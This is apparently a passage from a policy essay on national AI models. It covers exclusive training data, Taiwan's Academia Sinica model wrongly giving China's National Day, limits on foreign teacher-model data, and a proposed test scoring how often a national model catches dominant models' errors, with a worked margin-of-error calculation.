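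Money for data could go to text that other developers don't have and that is relevant to questions people will ask, such as unpublished guidance from tax offices or transcripts of old broadcasts. An early example from Taiwan shows the risk of relying on other people's text. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, released a trial model that gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is mainland China's National Day. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and hallucination, but Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such errors worse.

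Lu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing training data erodes the advantage a national model gets from exclusive data. A government could publish most of the data and give independent auditors access to the rest, but it would lose some of the public scrutiny that makes a project like Apertus easy to trust.

Limits on training data generated by teacher models should depend on whether anyone can check the teachers' answers. A funder could allow unlimited verified examples and cap the rest, or pay for two small models that differ only in whether they used foreign teachers. Comparing the two models' errors would show how much limiting foreign teacher data increases independence and reduces accuracy.

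The most direct measure would be to score entries on how their errors overlap with those of dominant models. The Korean contest's published scores include no such measure. A funder could add one as follows:

1. Write a secret set of questions on the work the model is meant to do, with answers that experts have checked.
2. Put the questions to several dominant models and record their errors.
3. Exclude any entry below a minimum accuracy, so that random or deliberately contrary answers can't win.
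4. For each remaining entry, measure the share of the dominant models' errors on which it is right, and the number of disputes it causes for each one.
5. Compare the results with those of a rival leading model, which is the alternative the government could buy.

In the earlier example, the national model and the rival would each catch 38% of the errors, but the rival would do much better on disputes. The national model would be worth funding as a check only if it did better than the rival on some subject, such as local law.

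The test would have to be large. If a dominant model errs on 5% of 1,000 questions, the score is based on only 50 errors, and a result of 38% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. With 10,000 questions, the margin falls to about 4 points. Writing that many local questions would be expensive, but a funder could reduce the number by choosing subjects where dominant models err more often. The funder would also need new questions for each round, since developers could train on the old ones.
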